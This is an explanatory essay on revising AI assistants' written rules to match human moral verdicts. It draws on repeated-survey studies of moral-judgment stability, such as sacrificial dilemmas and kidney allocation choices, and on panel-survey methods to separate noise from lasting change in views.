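# Can AI rules keep up with human moral judgments that change over time?

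## What it means to revise AI rules against human moral verdicts

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions that nobody scripted an answer to, including moral ones. To guide the answers, the companies that build these assistants write rules, which are principles in ordinary language that tell an assistant how to behave in a class of cases. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its rulebook the Model Spec. The first version dates from 2024, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), and the company's *Model Release Notes* list four updates between September 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic's counterpart for Claude is a "constitution" that directly shapes the model's behavior through training, according to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026).

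One way to improve an AI assistant's rules is to show people hard cases, ask what the assistant should do, and reword the rules until they fit the answers. But the same person may judge the same case differently a week later, and a whole country may judge it differently after thirty years.

### One rule and one hard case

Take a rule on when an assistant may withhold a painful truth. Version 1 reads: *Do not leave out information that bears on what the user has told you.*

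A man is writing a eulogy for his brother and gives the assistant ten years of the brother's emails to search for stories. He mentions that he is glad they made up after a quarrel over money. The emails clearly show that the brother never forgave him. The man has not asked about this, and the funeral is tomorrow. Should the assistant tell him?

A developer puts the case to a panel of 100 people. Each person gives a verdict, meaning one person's moral judgment on one described case on one occasion. The scale runs from 1 (the assistant must tell him) to 7 (the assistant should keep it to itself). The panel's average is 5. A strict reading of version 1 puts the case at about 2, three points below the panel's average. The developer writes version 2: *You may leave out a painful fact the user has not asked about, if no decision of the user's depends on it.* This puts the case at about 4. The developer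 then tests version 2 on the eulogy and on similar cases, such as one where the man asks outright whether his brother forgave him and one where he plans to tell the widow that the quarrel was over. Where the new wording and the panel disagree, the developer rewords the rule again. This cycle of posing hard cases, collecting verdicts and changing the rules to fit them is the revision loop.

Existing rules don't settle the eulogy case. The American Medical Association (AMA) faces a similar conflict between a patient's welfare and autonomy. Its code of ethics treats withholding information without the patient's knowledge or consent as unacceptable, except in an emergency when the patient cannot make an informed decision, and the doctor should then disclose it once the emergency is over. But patients usually have decisions to make that depend on what the doctor knows, and it isn't clear that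 the man with the eulogy has any. Under the Model Spec, an assistant should be polite without telling white lies, where these could amount to sycophancy and work against the user's best interest. An omission is not quite a lie, though, and reasonable people will disagree about what is in this man's best interest the night before a funeral.

*Case Repositories* (2023) was an early proposal for experts, the public and language models to assemble a store of judged cases, which would serve as precedents alongside an AI system's written principles. As *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the reasoning for using cases, people can often agree on what to do in a particular case even when they can't agree on the broader principle or what it means. It is also hard to predict from an abstract principle what a model will do with a new case.

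*Botender* (2025), which describes a system for communities that want to design a bot together, borrows the method of reflective equilibrium from the political philosopher John Rawls. In this method, a person goes back and forth between general principles and judgments on cases until the two agree. The most useful cases for a panel's list are often those where the judgment conflicts with the principle, or where people's judgments diverge. Someone using Rawls's method who notices a conflict may revise the principle, or keep it and drop the judgment. The basic revision loop changes only the rule, so any change in the verdicts, for good reasons or bad ones, directly affects the rule.

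### Running the loop

Comparing a written rule with many people's ratings is the difficult step. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people each ranked four candidate answers to a series of prompts, and a reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. People and model agreed about 80% of the time. Where they disagreed, a model proposed changes to the text and kept the ones that raised the agreement, while a researcher separately drafted changes by hand. OpenAI warns that the ranking depends on which model is used, so the "2" and "4" in the eulogy example are less certain than they look. OpenAI also did not take the final proposals back to the participants, so the process lacked the step in which the panel would assess version 2.

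*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a version without human judges. One language model rewords a rule, a second applies the new wording to a set of scenarios, and the researchers calculate the entropy of its judgments, a measure of how much they vary. They stop when another round would lower the average entropy by less than 0.01. This stopping rule is sensible when the judge is a frozen model, because its tendencies will be the same next year, but a human panel's tendencies might change. A rule revised to match a panel's verdicts in March can be wrong by September, even if its wording stays the same. OpenAI acknowledges that the methods in its own exercise do not yet capture how principles shift over time.

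### A view plus noise

Suppose the developer asks one panel member to rate the eulogy case again after three months. She first gave it a 3, on the side of telling him, and now gives it a 5. This counts as a reversal because her rating crossed the midpoint, but she may not have changed her mind.

The simplest useful model splits each answer in two:

observed verdict = underlying view + noise

Her underlying view is the average answer she would give if the developer could ask her many times in the same week. Noise is temporary variation in her answers that reflects no change in that view, for example because she was tired or skimmed the line about the funeral. It pushes some answers up and others down, and over enough occasions it averages out to zero. Drift is a lasting change in the underlying view itself.

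In symbols, her answer on occasion *t* is *y*(*t*) = *u*(*t*) + *e*(*t*), where *u* is the view and *e* the noise. The developer sees only *y*. With two answers in hand there is a single difference to go on:

*y*(2) − *y*(1) = [*u*(2) − *u*(1)] + [*e*(2) − *e*(1)]

That number combines any change of view with the change in noise, and both answers contain noise. If the noise in each answer has a typical size (a standard deviation) of one point, the difference between the two answers has a typical size of about 1.4 points. If the noise also follows a bell curve, the answers will differ by two points or more about one time in six, even when the person's view hasn't changed.

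The model is crude. Some people may have no view about eulogies and dead brothers until they have to give one in a survey, and for them "underlying view" means only a tendency to answer a certain way. The model still works as long as there is such a tendency to measure.

Collecting judgments on more occasions helps. The table shows invented answers from four panel members who each judge the eulogy case every three months for two years.

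| Pattern | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise around a fixed view of 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Cycle that repeats every year | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Slow drift, with some noise | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Sudden shift after Q1, with some noise | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

After two quarters, the four people are indistinguishable because all have answered 3 and then 5. A third answer only separates them into pairs. The noisy person and the slowly drifting person have both answered 3, 5, 4, while the cyclical person and the person whose view shifted suddenly have both answered 3, 5, 5. By the eighth quarter, all four patterns can be told apart. The noisy person averages 3.75 in the first year and 4.25 in the second, which is no trend worth acting on. The drifting person's average rises from 4 to 5.75.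 After the sudden shift, that person's answers stay scattered around 5. The cyclical person's answers in the second year repeat those from the first. Her view does change, but it doesn't count as drift because it returns to where it was.

Even eight answers are not many. One year of the cycle would look like a temporary shift, and a forty-year swing looks like drift to anyone with ten years of data.

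Each pattern calls for a different response. If a developer had moved the rule to 5 after the second quarter, the change would have been right for the person whose judgments shifted suddenly. It would have been early for the person whose judgments drifted, and the rule would have needed further changes. It would have been a mistake for the person with noisy judgments, because the rule should have stayed at 4.

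### One person's instability and a population's

A sensible developer bases a rule on many people's answers rather than one person's, because averaging greatly reduces noise. If each person's noise has a typical size of one point and is independent of everyone else's, the noise in the average of *N* people has a typical size of 1/√*N* points. That is a tenth of a point for 100 people and about three hundredths for 1,000. Individuals can therefore reverse their answers often while the average barely changes. Averaging does not reduce shared drift, however. If everyone's view moves up by 0.4 points, the average also moves up by 0.4, however large the panel.

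Some noise in a survey of moral verdicts affects everyone at once. If a newspaper runs a story on the morning of the survey about a chatbot that devastated a mourner, the whole panel leans toward wanting the chatbot to stay silent that day. Surveying more people won't remove that lean, but surveying on more dates will.

When people sometimes answer a yes-or-no question against their own view, the survey result shifts toward an even split. Suppose 90% of a population think the assistant should keep quiet, but on any given day each person has a 20% chance of answering against their own view. The survey will then find 74% for keeping quiet (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), no matter how many people it reaches. This noise also makes real changes in opinion look smaller, at 60% of their true size in this example.

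A panel's average can also stay the same even though every member's judgment has changed, if half become more lenient and half become stricter by the same amount. Conversely, the average for a whole population can shift without anyone changing their mind, because older generations die and younger ones replace them, which demographers call cohort replacement.

The usual measure of stability is the test-retest correlation, the correlation between people's answers to a set of questions and the same people's answers when asked again. It is 1 when the first answers predict the second perfectly along a rising line, and about 0 when they predict nothing. In the simple model, if no one's view has changed, the correlation equals the variance of people's views divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of one point, the correlation is about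 0.69 on a case that splits people, where views have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. On a case where people mostly agree, with a standard deviation of half a point, it drops to 0.2, even though each person is just as steady. A low correlation may therefore reflect only how little people disagreed in the first place.

The test-retest correlation also misses changes that everyone shares. It detects changes in people's ratings relative to one another, but if every panel member's rating rises by exactly one point, the correlation is still a perfect 1. Shared changes matter most for revising a rulebook. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, a study in which people rated the same moral scenarios in two waves a week apart, therefore also counts rating shifts, which are any changes between the waves, and rating reversals, which are shifts that cross the midpoint. A move from 3 to 5 is a reversal,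 while an equally large move from 5 to 7 is not. For a rule that must either permit silence or forbid it, whether a rating crosses the midpoint may be what matters.

### Gain, lag and oscillation

The other half of the problem is how far each revision moves the rule. Gain is the fraction of the gap between the rule and the verdicts that one revision closes. When the developer replaced version 1 with version 2, the rule went from 2 to 4 while the panel's average was 5, so the revision closed two of the three points, a gain of two thirds. A gain of 1 sets the rule to the panel's latest average, including any noise, and a gain above 1 overshoots it. Drafters set the gain implicitly, by how far they let each round of verdicts change the wording.

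Lag is how far a rule trails a moving target. Suppose the panel's average rises by 0.4 points a quarter, and the developer needs three quarters to collect verdicts, draft a change and get it approved. Even if the new rule matches the old verdicts exactly, it will be 1.2 points behind when it arrives. The assistant may be further behind, since training can lag updates to the text, as OpenAI acknowledges of its own models.

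Oscillation means that a rule swings repeatedly from one side of its target to the other. The cyclical row of the table gives an example. If the developer copies each of the panel's answers exactly, but two quarters late, the rule is at 3 in the third quarter while the panel's view is at 5. In the fourth quarter the rule has moved to 5 and the view is back at 3. The rule remains on the wrong side of the midpoint in every quarter to the end of the row, although every revision followed the evidence. A rule can also oscillate around a panel's view even when that view is constant, if each revision overshoots.

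All of this makes the simplifying assumption that people's verdicts do not respond to the rule. Over a long enough time, that is probably false. People who spend years with assistants that keep quiet about unforgiving brothers may come to think that a decent assistant does exactly that, and their verdicts will then agree with the rule partly because the rule produced them. But without the assumption it is very hard to say what the rule is following, so the assumption stays in place here until there is evidence on how badly it fails.

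OpenAI wants the Model Spec to be able to evolve without becoming "an unstable moving target". People need to be able to predict what an assistant will do, so a rule that changed with every survey would be of little use to them even if it were right each time. A revision loop can therefore fail by following human moral verdicts too slowly or too readily. When the verdicts are noisy and may also be drifting, whether the loop tracks them, lags behind them or oscillates around them depends first on how large the noise and the drift are.

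## Experiments that ask the same people the same moral question again

The direct way to measure noise is to ask the same people about the same case again, before many of them have had reason to change their view. Psychologists have done this mostly with sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by causing the death of one. In *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian* (2017), Helzer and colleagues gave such dilemmas to 122 adults in two sessions. According to Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, participants answered yes or no to five dilemmas and answered them again at least eight days later. Each person's average answer in the first session correlated with their average in the second at 0.66. In two further experiments, with 130 and 327 people, participants made 32 judgments across eight contexts known to sway such answers. People who were more willing than most to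 sacrifice one person in one context tended to be more willing in the others too. The researchers concluded that moral judgment is strongly consistent, at least on this dimension.

An average can stay steady while individual answers change. Someone who approves of three sacrifices out of five in both sessions gets the same score twice, even if she approves of a different three. That may not matter much for a rule that covers many cases. But a developer who rewords a rule because of one case, such as the eulogy, needs to know how stable people's judgments of that case are.

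### Six dilemmas, a week apart

For *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong recruited 461 people, nearly all of them British, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants rated six dilemmas on a seven-point scale from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it", and rated them again six to eight days later. The researchers changed the characters' names between the two rounds so that fewer people would recognise the stories. The final sample was 288 people, after some dropped out and the researchers excluded anyone who failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions.

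| What the character could do to save five people | Correlation | Ratings that moved | Ratings that reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a shark toward a lone swimmer | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
| Divert poison gas into a room with one worker | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
| Push a man off a footbridge to stop a railroad car | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
| Kill a healthy patient for the organs | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
| Cut a fellow hostage's throat | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
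| Smother a crying baby to stay hidden from soldiers | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |
| All six | 0.66 | 49% | 14% |

About half of the ratings changed, by nearly two points on average. One in seven crossed the midpoint, and those changed by 3.6 points on average, so they weren't mainly small shifts such as from a 3 to a 5. Of the six cases, the organ case has the fewest reversals, but its correlation is below average, probably because people disagree so little about the surgeon.

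Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that their test-retest correlation of 0.66 matches the one Helzer and colleagues found. The match is partly a coincidence, because one number describes averages over five dilemmas, which are normally steadier, and the other describes single dilemmas. Psychologists conventionally call a correlation of 0.70 or more adequate, so 0.66 falls slightly short. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong are still concerned, because researchers sometimes use a single dilemma to classify people as utilitarian or not, and on these figures about one person in seven would be classified differently a week later.

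The data don't support the harmless explanation that people picked more extreme numbers the second time because they felt surer of themselves. Only 45% of the ratings that moved but stayed on the same side of the midpoint became more extreme, and greater confidence couldn't explain a move to the opposite side.

### Whether people had changed their minds

If participants changed their answers because they had thought about the dilemmas during the week, a developer might well want to follow the new answers. To test this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited everyone back for a third wave after another six to eight days, and 241 people completed it and passed the check. Ratings in the second and third waves correlated at 0.74, and 12% reversed.

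Someone who changes her mind for a reason should usually stick with the new verdict, but these participants often didn't. Those who had reversed a rating between the first two waves had about five times the odds of reversing it again between the second and third.

The size of the shifts supports the same conclusion. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), a master's thesis that uses the same data, reports a slope of −0.39 between the two successive shifts in a rating. A three-point rise in one interval went with a fall of about 1.2 points in the other. Pure noise would give a slope of −0.5. If the underlying view is fixed, each shift is the difference between the noise in two answers, so its variance is twice the noise variance. The noise in the middle answer counts toward both shifts with opposite signs, so their covariance is minus the noise variance. Lasting changes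 of view that arrive independently in each interval would add to the variance of the shifts but not change the covariance, which would pull the slope toward zero. On that model, the share of the shifts' variance that comes from lasting change is 1 − 2 × 0.39, or 22%.

The 22% is a rough estimate because the calculation assumes that noise is equally large in each wave and doesn't carry over between weeks. A bad mood that lasted two weeks, or a participant repeating last week's answer from memory, would therefore look like lasting change. Still, most of the change seems to have been temporary.

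Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also tested whether more reflective people changed their judgments more, as they should have if reflection drove the changes. Participants completed a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking (the willingness to look for evidence against one's own views), another on how much they enjoy thinking hard, and a test of short problems with tempting wrong answers. Open-mindedness scores did not predict reversals. The other two scores predicted them very weakly and in opposite directions, and the questionnaire on enjoying thought had too little internal consistency for its result to be strong evidence.

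Almost half of the participants (46.5%) said they had thought about the scenarios outside the study or discussed them with someone, and 16% said they had changed their mind about at least one as a result. These people accounted for 19% of the reversals between the first two waves and 19% of those between the second and third. That is only slightly more than their share, and some of them hadn't changed any of their ratings.

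These results don't rule out reasoned change. A participant could have found a reason to switch and then a better reason to switch back, and people are often poor at reporting their own thinking. Reasons can also change moral judgments, since other experiments have found that a compelling counter-argument changes some people's verdicts. But nobody gave these participants an argument, and few seem to have found one themselves.

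### What a 14% reversal rate can mean

Noise can come from people who have a view but occasionally answer against it, or from people who have no view. We can see the difference by treating each answer as a yes or no.

Suppose everyone has a settled view and answers against it with probability *p* on any occasion, independently of other occasions. A person's two answers disagree when exactly one of them goes against that view, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Setting this to 0.14 gives *p* = 0.076, so each person would answer against their own view about one time in thirteen.

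Now suppose that a fraction *q* of people have no view and pick either answer with equal probability, while the rest never slip. People with no view reverse half the time, so *q*/2 = 0.14 and *q* = 28%. The same reversal rate is therefore consistent with everyone having a view or with more than a quarter of people having none.

Asking a third time doesn't distinguish people who answer as if by coin toss from people with a settled view who occasionally slip. A coin-tosser who has just reversed will reverse again with probability one half. Someone with a settled view who has just reversed gave one true answer and one slip, and the slip is equally likely to have come first or second. If it came second, she will almost certainly reverse again, and if it came first, she will almost certainly keep her answer, so her probability of reversing is also one half. The same holds for any mixture of the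 two groups, as long as the noise is independent each time. Since the overall reversal rate has to remain at 14%, only about 8% of the people who gave the same answer the first two times should reverse on the third.

Somewhat fewer than half of the participants who reversed their judgment once reversed it again. Taken at face value, the fivefold odds that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong report imply about a third, and the larger odds ratio in Rehren's thesis, 7.6, implies closer to two fifths. Lasting changes of judgment may explain some of the gap below one half. Some of it probably comes from the method, because the statistical model already allows for some people and some dilemmas being less stable than others, and because a participant who moves back to the midpoint doesn't count as having reversed.

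One way to tell the two kinds of noise apart is to count how many of their answers to the six dilemmas each person reversed. The table compares the participants' results with the two models' predictions.

| Dilemmas reversed, out of six | Participants | Everyone slips 7.6% of the time | The same 28% toss a coin every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 40% | 72% |
| One | 33% | 40% | 3% |
| Two | 16% | 16% | 7% |
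| Three | 4% | 3% | 9% |
| Four or more | 1% | under 1% | 10% |

The results are close to what we would expect if everyone occasionally slipped, and very far from what we would expect if a fixed group of people answered at random. Slightly more people never changed an answer than the slipping model predicts, so some people are probably a bit steadier than others. But another explanation fits equally well. If 28% of people have no view on each dilemma, but a different 28% for each one, the predictions are the same as in the middle column. Someone may have a clear view on the surgeon dilemma and none on the gas dilemma. To tell these two explanations apart, a researcher would have to ask people about the same case many more than three times.

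### Ten sessions of kidney cases

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked the same people moral questions repeatedly, using cases closer to those AI developers ask about. Participants chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In Study Two, the larger of two experiments, they saw each patient's expected gain in years of life, number of elderly dependents, years already spent on the waiting list, weekly hours of work after the transplant, and weight category. They made 60 choices per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices recurred, each appearing twice per session with the patients and their features in a different order.

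The measure was response stability, the share of a person's answers to a repeated case that match that person's most frequent answer. Its lowest possible value is 50%. On three choices that were meant to be easy, people averaged between 99.0% and 99.6%. In one of these, the first patient would gain 20 years and the second would gain five. The first patient also had two dependents, while the second had none, and had waited longer.

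Stability for the three controversial choices was 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9%. The most evenly split choice was between a patient who would gain 10 years, had a dependent and had spent five years on the list, and a patient who would gain 20 years and work twice the hours, but had no dependents and had spent three years on the list. People chose the first patient 53% of the time. Allowing for differences between participants, two answers from the same person to the same controversial case would disagree roughly 17 to 20% of the time, as often as in the least stable of the sacrificial dilemmas.

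In the smaller Study One, only one of the three cases the researchers intended to be controversial divided people, and stability on that case was 89.7%.

With up to 20 answers per person, the two models of noise make different predictions. If everyone slipped at the same rate of 14%, at most about one person in eight would have been perfectly stable on a controversial case, but 15 to 23 of just over 50 people were. If everyone was either perfectly steady or choosing at random, hardly anyone would have scored between 80% and 99%, but 20 to 25 people did. Another eight or nine people on each case scored below 70%, which is where people choosing at random would mostly fall. (They would average about 59% over 20 answers, because the score counts whichever patient a person chose more often.) People seem to range continuously from complete certainty to none.

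How consistently a person answers depends partly on how close the call is. Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature, then added up the weights to get a priority score for each patient. On the controversial cases, the further apart a participant's scores for the two patients were, the more stable the answers, with a correlation of 0.43. Some of that link may be built in, because the answers to the repeated cases helped to determine the weights. But it is consistent with the response times. On all three controversial cases, people took longer when they went against their usual choice. On the evenly split case, those answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual choice. If people had been clicking carelessly, the unusual answers would more likely have been fast.

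The researchers also trained a separate statistical model on each session's answers and compared the models' predictions over every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs, only seven points more than models of two different people, which agreed on 73%. This gap would probably have been wider in a fairer comparison, since the models of different people were trained on all ten sessions. Some disagreement between models of the same person was inevitable because each session provided only sixty answers. However, models trained in the same way on simulated answers from one fixed rule agreed 89% of the time, so people were less consistent than a fixed rule.

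These figures include only people who answered at least half of the questions. In Study One, 17 of the 30 people recruited answered everything and 19 answered at least half. In Study Two, 29 of the 82 recruited answered everything and 52 answered at least half. The people who dropped out were probably less careful than those who stayed, so the real instability may be greater.

Boerstler and colleagues note that people's answers are least stable on close calls, which are also the most informative cases about where people draw the line. This is the most awkward finding here for a revision loop. A developer should expect figures like 86%, and testing the survey on easy questions would make the answers seem more stable than they are on close calls.

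### What asking again can fix

Suppose the developer asks each panel member about the case three times, on different days, and counts the majority answer. If everyone has a view but answers contrary to it 7.6% of the time, the majority answer will be contrary to it only 1.6% of the time, and two such majorities from the same person would disagree about 3% of the time, down from 14%. If 28% of people are instead answering at random, their majority answers will be random too, and the rate of disagreement will stay at 14%.

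Real panels fall in between. If someone gives her usual answer 90% of the time, the majority of three answers will match it 97% of the time. At 80%, the majority will match it 90% of the time. If she gives each answer half the time, asking more often doesn't help, because she has no settled view to find. But asking repeatedly does identify people like her, and a developer could then record them as undecided, which is more accurate than recording either answer.

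An undecided person may be torn, or she may think that both options are fine. If most of a panel is indifferent between telling the grieving brother and keeping quiet, a rule could favor either option without offending many of them. Boerstler and colleagues add that the people affected may not be indifferent. For example, patients who need a kidney care which of them gets it, even if a participant doesn't.

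If the developer only wants the panel's average, asking the same people again is a poor use of money. Three hundred verdicts from 300 people give a more precise average than 300 verdicts from 100 people, because adding people averages out the differences between them as well as the noise in each person's answers. The reason to repeat some questions is to measure that noise.

A developer can use the 14% reversal rate to estimate how large a change in survey results to ignore. If 14% of verdicts reverse at random in both directions, the share of a panel on one side of a question will typically change by √(0.14/*N*) between two surveys, even if nobody's view has changed. This is 3.7 percentage points for 100 people and 1.2 for 1,000. If support for keeping quiet rises from 60% to 64% in the same panel of 100, the change may be only noise. In a panel of 1,000, the same rise is unlikely to be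 individual noise, although a newspaper story could still have caused it. If each survey uses a new panel, the threshold has to be higher because the two groups of people also differ.

The same point applies to the evenly split kidney case. As Boerstler and colleagues argue, instability makes it hard to be sure that the patient chosen 53% of the time is really the favorite, but so does the small sample. With 52 people, the sampling error on that figure would be about seven percentage points even if everyone always gave the same answer.

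### Letting people reconsider

Another approach is to get better verdicts by giving people a chance to reconsider. In Study Two of the kidney experiments, participants had to confirm each choice in a window before it counted. They went back less than 2% of the time, even on the controversial cases. So the choices that differed from one day to the next were not accidental clicks, and simply asking people whether they are sure does little to prevent such differences.

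Showing people how their verdicts relate to each other has a larger effect. *Fallible but improvable*, a study for a 2026 conference, used pairs of cases that are morally equivalent but described differently. In its main experiment, 1,313 people rated five such pairs on a six-point scale, then rated them again in the same session. In the first round, 62% of the pairs received different ratings, though even a one-point difference counted.

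People who saw the cases again one at a time reduced their total inconsistency by an average of 23%. The reduction was 38% for people who saw both cases of a pair on one screen, and 48% for a third group, who first saw their own earlier ratings and had to say whether these were consistent. The difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Only 46% of the pairs that started out inconsistent ended with identical ratings, while 30% didn't change and 7% got worse.

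Some of the pairs that started furthest apart would have moved closer by chance. But the total also includes pairs that started out consistent and could only get worse, so chance can't explain why it fell. A more serious worry is that people, especially in the third group, may have guessed what the researchers wanted. The whole experiment also took place in one short session, so it can't show whether the reconsidered verdicts would have been any steadier a month later. Two ratings can also agree even if the person didn't think carefully about either.

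Even so, presenting cases side by side takes little effort. A developer could show the panel the eulogy case next to the one in which the man asks outright whether his brother forgave him, and let people adjust both answers. The developer would learn more about where the line should go from these revised answers than from answers to each case judged separately.

### What online panels and invented cases can show

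Most of these participants judged fictional emergencies online for small payments. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong paid a dollar a wave, and Rehren's instructions asked people to "suspend disbelief". Some psychologists object that people don't take such tasks seriously enough for their answers to resemble real moral judgments. If so, much of the 14% would be measurement error, and the same people might judge consistently when something was at stake.

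These experiments could overstate or understate how much people's moral judgments change. Careless answers would make judgments look less stable than they are, and in the second wave alone, 68 of the 356 people who returned failed the attention check. Excluding them helps, but a person can pass a check and still skim a dilemma. People who remember their earlier answer may also repeat it to seem consistent, which would make judgments look more stable than they are. By the tenth kidney session, some participants must have recognised the repeated patients.

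This is a serious problem for philosophers, who want to know about moral judgment itself, but it matters less for a developer who revises rules to fit survey answers. The roughly 1,000 people in OpenAI's exercise were also judging invented prompts with nothing at stake for themselves. If surveys of this kind add noise, that noise affects the revisions, whatever people would have decided in real life. But a developer can't assume that the figures apply to other kinds of people. Doctors or kidney patients might answer questions about kidneys much more consistently than the people in these small, mostly American samples, or might waver over different cases.

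People's answers to dilemmas built to pull them in two directions might be unusually unstable. To check, Rehren collected retest figures for two questionnaires that ask people whether they agree with general moral statements. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire covers harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, with statements such as "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed." The Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire covers seven areas, including family, property and the duty to return favors.

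| What people judged | Time between waves | People | Correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sacrificial dilemmas | 6–8 days | 288 | 0.55–0.74 |
| Moral Foundations, averaged by topic | 37 days on average | 123 | 0.68–0.82 |
| Moral Foundations, averaged by topic | 30 days | 137 | 0.46–0.75 |
| Morality-as-Cooperation, averaged by topic | 30 days | 137 | 0.66–0.87 |
| Moral Foundations, single statements | 1 year | 127 | 0.73–0.83 |
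| Moral Foundations, single statements | 2.5 years | 127 | 0.68–0.73 |

Rehren had expected the dilemmas to be less stable than the statements, but concluded that they were not unusual. The overlapping ranges support that conclusion, but the three middle rows use averages, which tend to be more stable than single answers. In the last two rows, which don't, single statements are about as stable over one to two and a half years as single dilemmas are over a week. General statements may well be steadier than verdicts on cases, although different samples and rating scales make the comparison loose. If so, developers face a trade-off between stability and agreement, because the argument for using concrete cases was that people agree on them more readily than on principles.

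There is some reason to expect general moral views to be firm. *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time* (Luttrell and Togans, 2020) starts from the observation that people tend to hold on to an attitude under direct challenge when they see a moral basis for it. But resisting a challenge is different from giving the same answer a month later. An attitude toward the death penalty, for example, may have had decades to become firm, while most people will first encounter the brother's emails in the survey.

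Reversals follow much the same pattern as the correlations. On the Moral Foundations statements, between 10% and 15% of answers changed sides over one year, depending on the topic, and between 13% and 20% over two and a half years. On the dilemmas, the share reached 14% in a week. If the two sets of questions are even roughly comparable, most of the reversals in a survey repeated after a year are noise that would have appeared within days, and any lasting change in people's views accounts for only a small share of them.

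## Panel surveys that re-interview the same people over years

People may have much more reason to change their minds over several years than over a week, and political scientists have argued since the 1960s about how often they do. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) drew on a panel survey, in which researchers interviewed the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960. As Dias (2025) recounts in *Are Principled Opinions More Likely to Stick?*, Converse found that only about 13 people in 20 took the same side of a policy question in successive interviews. Answering by coin toss would have produced 10 in 20, and he expected 18 in 20 among members of Congress. He argued that many citizens have no opinion on such questions and invent one to satisfy the interviewer. Political scientists call these invented opinions non-attitudes.

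In 1975 Christopher Achen argued that much of the apparent change was measurement error caused by ambiguous questions. Once he corrected for the error statistically, people's opinions looked much more stable. In 1992 John Zaller and Stanley Feldman offered another explanation, that people answer from whichever considerations happen to be on their minds. Someone might judge the eulogy case one way after a conversation about honesty and another way after a funeral, and both answers would draw on things she believes.

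A developer would respond differently to each diagnosis. If Converse is right, the developer should count many panel members as undecided. If Achen is right, the developer should reword the question. If Zaller and Feldman are right, it would help to show everyone the main considerations before they answer, or to ask on several days. Converse's figure isn't enough to tell which diagnosis is right, because, like the 14% reversal rate on the dilemmas, it could come from people with no view or from people who sometimes answer against the view they have.

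All three explanations treat the changes as temporary. To check that, a researcher needs at least three interviews.

### How a third interview separates noise from drift

Noise in one interview is unrelated to noise in the next, so it lowers the match between two answers equally whether they are two years apart or four. Lasting changes accumulate, so they lower the match more over the longer gap.

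The sociologist David Heise turned this idea into formulas in 1969. Call the correlation between answers in waves 1 and 2 *r*₁₂, and so on. Reliability is the share of the variance in people's answers that comes from their underlying views rather than from noise. Stability is the correlation between those underlying views in one wave and in another. If reliability is the same in every wave, each observed correlation equals reliability times stability. If views also change by independent steps, the stability over the whole period is the product of the stabilities over its two halves:

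*r*₁₂ = reliability × stability₁₂

*r*₂₃ = reliability × stability₂₃

*r*₁₃ = reliability × stability₁₂ × stability₂₃

Multiplying the top two lines and dividing by the third cancels both stabilities. Dividing the third line by the second leaves only the stability from wave 1 to wave 2:

reliability = *r*₁₂ × *r*₂₃ / *r*₁₃

stability₁₂ = *r*₁₃ / *r*₂₃

Suppose a developer asks a panel about the same case in three successive years, and both one-year correlations are 0.66, the same as for the sacrificial dilemmas after a week. The developer needs the two-year correlation to interpret them.

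| Wave 1 with 2 | Wave 2 with 3 | Wave 1 with 3 | Reliability | Stability from wave 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

If all three correlations are 0.66, the changes in people's answers are all noise. If the two-year correlation is 0.60 instead, views have drifted somewhat, but noise still explains most of the gap from a perfect correlation. If it is 0.44, there is no noise, and every changed answer reflects a lasting change of view. A developer who stopped after two waves would see 0.66 in all three cases and couldn't tell them apart.

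The method needs a large panel. With 100 people, two of these correlations typically differ by about 0.06 through chance alone, which is the whole difference between the first two rows. With 1,000 people, they typically differ by about 0.02. Like any test-retest correlation, the formulas also can't detect a shift that everyone shares.

Converse's panel came close to the top row, with two-year correlations almost as low as the four-year ones. This is good evidence that most of the changes were temporary. It doesn't show which explanation of the noise is right, because non-attitudes, ambiguous questions and passing considerations all produce the same pattern.

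### Settled dispositions and active updating

Heise's formulas take it for granted that views move by lasting steps, and then estimate how large the steps are. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, wanted to test that assumption against its main rival. Their settled dispositions model is the view-plus-noise model with a view that never changes, so each person has a fixed baseline. In their active updating model, a person starts from the previous answer and adds something new, which then carries over to later answers:

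*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *v*(*t*)

A person can have a settled disposition without having a firm opinion. Someone who picks an answer at random every time also fits the model, because nothing that happens to her between interviews has a lasting effect on her answers.

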